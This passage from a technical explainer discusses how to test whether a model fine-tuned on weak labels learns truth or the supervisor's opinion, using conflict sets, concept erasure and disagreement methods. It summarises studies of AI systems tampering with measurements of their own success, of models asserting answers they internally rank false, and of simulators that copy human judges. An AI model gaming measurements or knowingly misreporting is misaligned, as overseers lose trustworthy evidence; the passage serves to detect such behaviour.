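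Liu and colleagues mention an earlier result in which this loss made models more biased on correctly labelled data with a spurious correlation, because it gives less weight to the examples that contradict the shortcut. The researchers also chose q and the fraction of examples to keep by trying several values. The only validation data they describe are balanced and correctly labelled, which a weak supervisor would not have.

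### What the student brings and what it can lose

A student may also succeed because it already has features that its teacher could not learn. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary and grammar as well as logical reasoning. In the paper's model, the answer depends on an easy direction, along which it rises or falls on average, and on a hard one, which affects it only in a more complicated way. A teacher that starts from random weights finds the easy direction after one step of gradient descent but not the hard one. The student, which learned the hard direction in pretraining, picks up the easy one after one step on the teacher's labels and keeps the hard one. Moniri and Hassani note that excessive training on those labels could make the student forget the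 hard direction, but their theorem covers only the single step. The result is encouraging if truth is a hard feature that the student learned in pretraining, but less so if pretraining also taught the student to predict people's opinions.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* shows how training for too long could undo an early success. Some of its inputs contain an easy signal, some a hard one and some both. The weak teacher can use only the easy signal, so it guesses on inputs that have just the hard one. These make up 30% of the data in the main simulation, so the teacher's accuracy is about 85%. The teacher labels inputs with both signals correctly, and the student also learns the hard signal from them. The paper proves that, with enough data, the student at an early point gives the right answer on every training example, including those with wrong labels. After that, the wrong labels dominate training.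 If the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 everywhere, the gradient from a wrong label is 99 times as strong as that from a correct one. In the simulation, the student's accuracy then fell back to about the teacher's level, although the paper doesn't prove that this decline must happen. In a test with modified images of handwritten digits, the student's advantage over its teacher was about 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 training images but only 0.7 points with 2,500.

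### Rivals that nobody has listed

These results are easiest to apply to truth and harm when the rival feature is already known. To predict whether a model will learn harm or alarming vocabulary, a researcher could measure the MDL of both, using correctly labelled requests such as "How to kill a Python process". The researcher could then test the prediction by fine-tuning on data with different shares of these requests. The MDL of truth is harder to measure on questions that people can't answer, because computing it requires the answers. Measuring it on easy questions would mean assuming that truth is as easy to extract on hard ones.

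Wrong labels can also make separating examples count against truth. In the grammar experiments, every separating example counts against the spurious feature. In the thousand statements, 175 labels favour truth over the person's opinion, but 75 favour the opinion. If the supervisor shares the person's opinion, all the separating examples count against truth. MDL might still help predict the outcome in such cases, but the published tests do not include them.

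The theory of mixtures has a similar gap, since it assumes that more labelled data would remove any systematic error the teacher makes. People who mistake a confident tone for truth will keep making that mistake however many examples they label. The theory therefore fits supervisors who have seen too few examples of a group better than supervisors who judge the group by the wrong rule. Its advice to match the labelled and unlabelled mixtures could even be harmful with the second kind of supervisor, if it meant leaving out the examples that would expose the rule.

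The worst case is a rival that nobody has thought of, because MDL(spurious) and the three shares are then undefined. Even a familiar rival is easy to overlook. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misbehave through narrow fine-tuning and then trained them on good examples. A handful of these seemed to repair the models almost at once. The researchers found only after seeing this result that differences in response length largely explained it, even though length is among the best-known rivals in preference data. When they evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

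Some methods don't depend on a list of rival features. Zhang and colleagues used random directions, and the remedy for the image models uses only the student's confidence. But the random directions can predict only after someone has scored the fine-tuned model's answers to enough questions. The confidence method doesn't need those scores, but a student that has learned an unlisted rival can be confident in it too.

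## How to check which feature a fine-tuned model follows

The most direct way to check which feature a fine-tuned model follows is to test it on a conflict set, the questions on which the candidate features disagree.

### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a small language model labels 10,000 statements as true or false, and a researcher wants to know what a larger model learns from being fine-tuned on those labels. The researcher picks statements whose truth they can look up, but keeps the correct answers out of the training data. They begin by listing the candidate features and a way to determine each one's value without using the fine-tuned model.

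| Labels | Candidate | How to determine its value |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | Look it up in a reference work |
| Truth | Text probability | Compare the base model's log probability for the statement with that for other endings |
| Truth | The labeller's opinion | Ask the labeller again in several different wordings |
| Truth | Assertive wording | Write an assertive and a hedged version of each statement |
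| Harm | Harm | Ask people who know the subject and the dialect |
| Harm | Trigger words | Check against a word list |
| Harm | Dialect | Have speakers of the dialect write matched versions |

Asking the labeller again separates its opinions from its random errors, since an opinion should survive a change of wording.

Next, the researcher measures how well each candidate fits the weak labels, and how decodable and salient it is in the base model. Correlations between candidates can distort these measurements. In the thousand statements, truth and the person's opinion agree 75% of the time, so a probe that detects only truth would still predict the opinion with an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for this AUROC, ½ + |β|/2, where β is how much more often one feature is present when the other is present than when it is absent (75%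 − 25% = 0.5). The difference in means for the opinion would also be half as long as the one for truth, even if the activations contained no trace of the opinion. The researcher can avoid these distortions by measuring the opinion separately among true statements and among false ones.

The researcher then writes down a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as "the model will match the opinion on more than half of the conflicts in at least four of five runs". Fixing thresholds in advance can leave results inconclusive. Sadeghi and Becker did this when they tested how well directions transfer between models, and nine of their 12 model pairs were inconclusive.

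The next step is to fine-tune the model, using several random seeds and model sizes. One copy should train on correct labels, to show that it can learn truth from this many examples. Another should train on labels with as many errors as the weak labels, but placed at random. The test should also include more than one architecture, because the features that models follow can differ between architectures. *UNMASK* (2026) tested which shortcuts fine-tuned classifiers use to judge whether one sentence implies another, with two architectures and three seeds. Six shortcuts affected both architectures, and three more affected only BERT.

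Finally, the researcher should score each model on the conflict items in the format in which people will use it, because a multiple-choice test could show that a model follows truth when its written answers don't. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. On new questions, the models wrote answers about as wrong as their training data, but still gave the true option a higher probability in a multiple-choice test. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The association between a model's claims and the facts in front of it, measured by Cramér's V (0 for none, 1 for perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269, although the model's multiple-choice answers suggested that it had not become confused about the facts.

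### How many conflict items are enough

Suppose the model matches the truth on 130 of 200 items on which truth and the labeller's opinion disagree. That is 65%, with a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 3.4 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 58% to 72%. It excludes 50%, so on items of this kind the model's answers match truth more often than opinion. With 50 items the interval would run from 52% to 78%, and narrowing it to three points either way would take about 970 items. Half the items should be true and half false. Otherwise, a model that answers "true" to everything could appear to follow one of the candidate features.

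The calculation assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 items are ten rewordings of each of 20 facts, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a fact, there are only 20 independent observations. The interval then runs from 44% to 86%. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole facts instead of single items when they estimate the interval.

The interval also describes only one trained model. Suppose five runs with different seeds give 50%, 58%, 65%, 72% and 80%. Their standard deviation is about 12 points, far more than the 3.4 we would expect from the choice of items alone. The interval for the average across runs is then roughly 50% to 80%, and only more runs would narrow it much.

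Even a precisely measured 65% agreement with truth has several possible explanations. The model may follow truth on topics it knows well and opinion on the others, which a breakdown by topic would reveal. It may also follow a third feature that happens to match truth on 65% of the items.

### Three candidates at once

Common misconceptions are a convenient source of test items where truth and opinion conflict. "A goldfish's memory lasts three seconds" is false, but many people believe it. They also repeat it often, so the sentence is probably likely to appear in text. If every conflict item is like this, a model that follows text probability scores the same as one that follows opinion.

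A three-way conflict set also includes items on which only opinion or only probability differs from the other two features. The table shows how often four imaginary models' answers would match the truth.

| Odd one out | Example | Follows truth | Follows opinion | Follows probability | Follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The goldfish statement | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opinion | "Canberra is the capital of Australia", if the labeller believes it is Sydney | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
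| Probability | "The city of Paris is not in France" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Each model has a different pattern of scores. A two-way set for truth and opinion would contain only the first two kinds of item. If the set had equal numbers of each, the model that follows probability would score 50%, and the researcher might conclude that the model relies equally on truth and opinion.

A set of k yes–no candidate features can disagree in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways. The four candidates for truth labels can disagree in seven ways, so 200 items for each would make 1,400 in total. A logistic regression of the model's answers on the four features can then estimate the weight of each. For harm, useful items have just one of the three features: a harmless question with an alarming word ("How to kill a Python process"), a harmful request in bland standard English, and a harmless comment in African American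 English.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) uses this kind of test on OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on synthetic data. Its categories separate models that have learned the task from those that have memorised training examples or prompt wordings. They also distinguish the shortcut of associating words with a subject area from that of associating sentence structure with it.

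### A benchmark with missing diamonds

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research (2023) built a working example of such a test, inspired by the vault in the report on eliciting latent knowledge. Their paper, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studies cases where an AI system might interfere with the measurements of its success.

In the main dataset, short Python programs put a diamond in a vault, and a robber and a protector then act on it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock, but all three measurements still come out positive because the rock is equally hard and the protector has overwritten the other two checks.

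The trainer knows the true outcome only for a "trusted" set of simple programs, in which the measurements always match it. The simplest baseline fine-tunes a model on this set alone. Other methods also use a larger "untrusted" set, which includes tampering but has labels only for the measurements. The diamond task had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10% were fake positives, with positive measurements but no diamond.

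The test measures a model's AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. A model that relies only on the measurements scores 0.5, because they are positive in both cases. Roger and colleagues used four datasets and models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

| Proxy | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three measurements of the vault | The diamond is there | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
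| What an auditor would find in a story | The AI in the story made its profit target | The best technique was far from perfect |
| Properties of an edited text | The original text met a condition that calls for them | Two techniques beat chance and the baselines |
| Results of a program's tests | The program is correct | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

For the diamonds, the paper's results section puts the four techniques well below a probe trained on the true outcomes, but its summary table describes them as close to that probe.

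Probes trained on the trusted set scored significantly below 0.5 on the stories. A model that uses only the auditor's findings could not score that low, so a third feature must have separated real from fake positives in the wrong direction. A two-way test can show that such a feature exists but can't identify it.

The technique that worked best on the stories trained a probe to recognise cases where the measurements contradicted each other. If tampering sometimes fails, the failed attempts leave such contradictions, and a probe that learns to detect them may also recognise successful tampering. With weak labels, disagreement between labellers might provide a similar clue, but only if their mistakes differ, because labellers who share a misconception will agree on the wrong label.

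### Has anyone run the full experiment?

A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no example of the full experiment on truth or harm. The search didn't cover blogs, forums or older papers, so one may exist.

Several studies have done part of this check. Liu and colleagues used weak labels, but with images instead of text. Canavan and colleagues used realistic text but did not fine-tune a model. The 2026 study of 663 feature pairs fine-tuned language models but did not use weak labels. Combining these designs would mostly require careful data collection, since each step already has a working method.

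### Comparing the model before and after training

A conflict set shows which feature the answers match, but not how training produced that result. We can also fit a direction for each candidate feature in both the base and fine-tuned models. If the model has learned the labeller's opinion, we might expect the opinion's direction to get stronger, or the average change in activations to point along it.

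This check can miss a change in what the model does with an unchanged feature. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained each model to assert one false fact, and every model did so in its answers. A truth probe still scored the true version well above the false one in some models, while in others the scores were nearly equal or reversed. A researcher who looked only at the probe would have concluded that some of these models still followed the truth.

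The direction may also be a poor guide, since the one that best detects a feature often differs from the one that best changes the model's behaviour.

### Erasing a candidate and retraining

If the model relies on the labeller's opinion, removing the opinion from its activations and training again should change the result. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, describes a way to remove everything that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. An activation x becomes

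x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the average activation the same with and without the concept. The paper proves that this is exactly what it takes to stop every linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess.

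In the thousand statements, erasing the opinion H leaves a single quantity, proportional to T − 0.5H.

| Truth T | Opinion H | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Positive values always mean "true". With the original labels, a difference-in-means probe now follows truth on all 250 conflicts, however strong H was before. With labels that copy H, what remains averages zero for both labels, so the probe learns nothing. Truth is still perfectly decodable, but these labels no longer help a linear probe find it.

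A nonlinear network could still reconstruct the opinion after the erasure, because both 0.5 and −1.5 mean that H is +1. It could then fit the copied labels perfectly. A fine-tuned language model is nonlinear, so it might do the same.

The table also illustrates a theorem by He and colleagues. If a concept correlates with the correct answer, linear erasure across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the answer or leave the concept detectable among examples with the same answer. In the table, the person's belief remains detectable among true statements, which score 1.5 if the person disbelieves them and 0.5 otherwise. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE. Their version erases the concept within each diagnosis. In the table's example, this method would leave only T, but fitting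 it requires correct answers, which weak supervision lacks.

Retraining can restore some of an erased feature's effect, even in a linear classifier. In an experiment reported in *LEACE*, a linear classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies. The gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession was 0.198. Erasing gender cut the gap to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158. A possible explanation, based on the theorem, is that LEACE equalises only the overall average activations of men and women, while the gap compares them within a profession.

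Later layers can rebuild a concept that researchers erased from an earlier one, so *LEACE* erases it at each layer in turn. Erasing part-of-speech information this way increased LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, apparently because it damaged other features too. Anyone who erases an opinion needs the same random comparison, or they may mistake general damage for the model's reliance on that opinion.

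Erasure has helped on the tampering benchmark. Roger and colleagues removed the direction that separated positive from negative measurements, then trained a probe on the trusted set. On the stories, this probe did better than the simple baselines but worse than the probe that looked for contradictions.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, removes the unwanted directions while the model trains, so training updates can't use them to reduce the loss. The finished model runs without the intervention. If the result on the conflict set changes, the removed directions probably mattered. If it doesn't, the model may have used a nonlinear trace of the concept or a rival feature that wasn't removed. Removing a direction that also partly represents truth could make the model worse at recognising truth.

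Interventions during training may also have effects outside the conflict set. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studies a related method that steers activations along the direction of a trait, such as sycophancy, during fine-tuning. It examines whether the method changes a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the trait has weakened and general ability looks intact. Earlier work on the method had not tested refusals.

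### Adding a few trusted labels

A researcher can also add correct labels for some conflict items to the training data and test the new model on other conflict items. If a few labels change its answers, the model had both features available and the weak labels did not determine which one it followed.

Choosing between two finished models takes few labels. Suppose one model follows truth, the other follows opinion, and a trusted labeller is wrong 10% of the time at random. With five items on which truth and opinion conflict, the majority of the labels favours the wrong model less than 1% of the time. If the labeller is wrong 40% of the time, the chance of choosing the wrong model rises to 32%. If the labeller shares the opinion, the labels tend to favour the wrong model, and collecting more of them makes the wrong choice more likely.

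Retraining is less predictable than choosing. Adding a few examples reversed Clymer and colleagues' result on sycophancy, but adding many more did not remove the preference for short answers. Even if the retrained model succeeds on one kind of conflict, it may still follow a rival feature that agrees with truth on all the added examples.

### When nobody knows the answers

The checks so far all require trusted answers to at least some conflict items, but weak supervision matters most where people don't have such answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that methods may fail silently in these cases, for example when a company uses one to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Researchers have three main substitutes for trusted answers.

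The first check uses easy conflicts, which are questions that the weak supervisor gets wrong but a careful expert can answer. They test real fine-tuning against real mistakes, so they give the best direct evidence that a model follows the truth rather than its supervisor's opinion. But the result may not carry over to harder questions. A probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on number comparisons detected malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. A more basic limit is that a human simulator that copies a careful expert would pass every such test.

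A researcher can test a model without knowing the correct answers by planting a feature. The researcher attaches a randomly chosen opinion to each hard question, then asks again with the opposite opinion. If 30% of the answers change with the opinion, the opinion influenced at least those 30%. This test extends the sanity check with inserted words to fine-tuned models. Failing it is strong evidence of a problem, but passing is only weak evidence of safety, because the model may still follow a natural rival feature that is more salient than the planted one.

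Researchers can also compare models trained in different ways. When two models disagree on a yes–no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of the hard questions, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one model is wrong on 10% or more. This check needs no labels, and researchers can use the models they already trained with different seeds. But agreement proves little, since all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

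In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained image classifiers on birds whose background always matched the kind of bird, so a classifier could fit every label using either the bird or the background. Two independently trained networks, when combined, had only 34.8% accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images. Using trusted labels to pick the better of the two gave only 36.0%, because both relied on the background.

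Their own method reached 82.4%. It trains one network with two output layers, called heads, that must both fit the labels. It also makes the heads' predictions as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled images where the type of bird no longer predicts the background. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer on these images could use the same feature. The researcher then labels the images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets more of them right. With four labels, this beat two other methods that used 128.

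Lee and colleagues tested their method mostly on images, and it still needs someone to judge the cases where the heads disagree. On questions beyond human knowledge, it could show that the training data don't determine the answer, but not which head is right.

Weak labels are also a problem because both heads have to fit the training labels. This works when bird and background fit the labels equally well. But if the labels copy the supervisor's opinion, the truth matches only 75% of the labels for the thousand statements, so training would penalise a head that followed the truth. Both heads could then learn versions of the opinion and agree on the questions where the supervisor is wrong.
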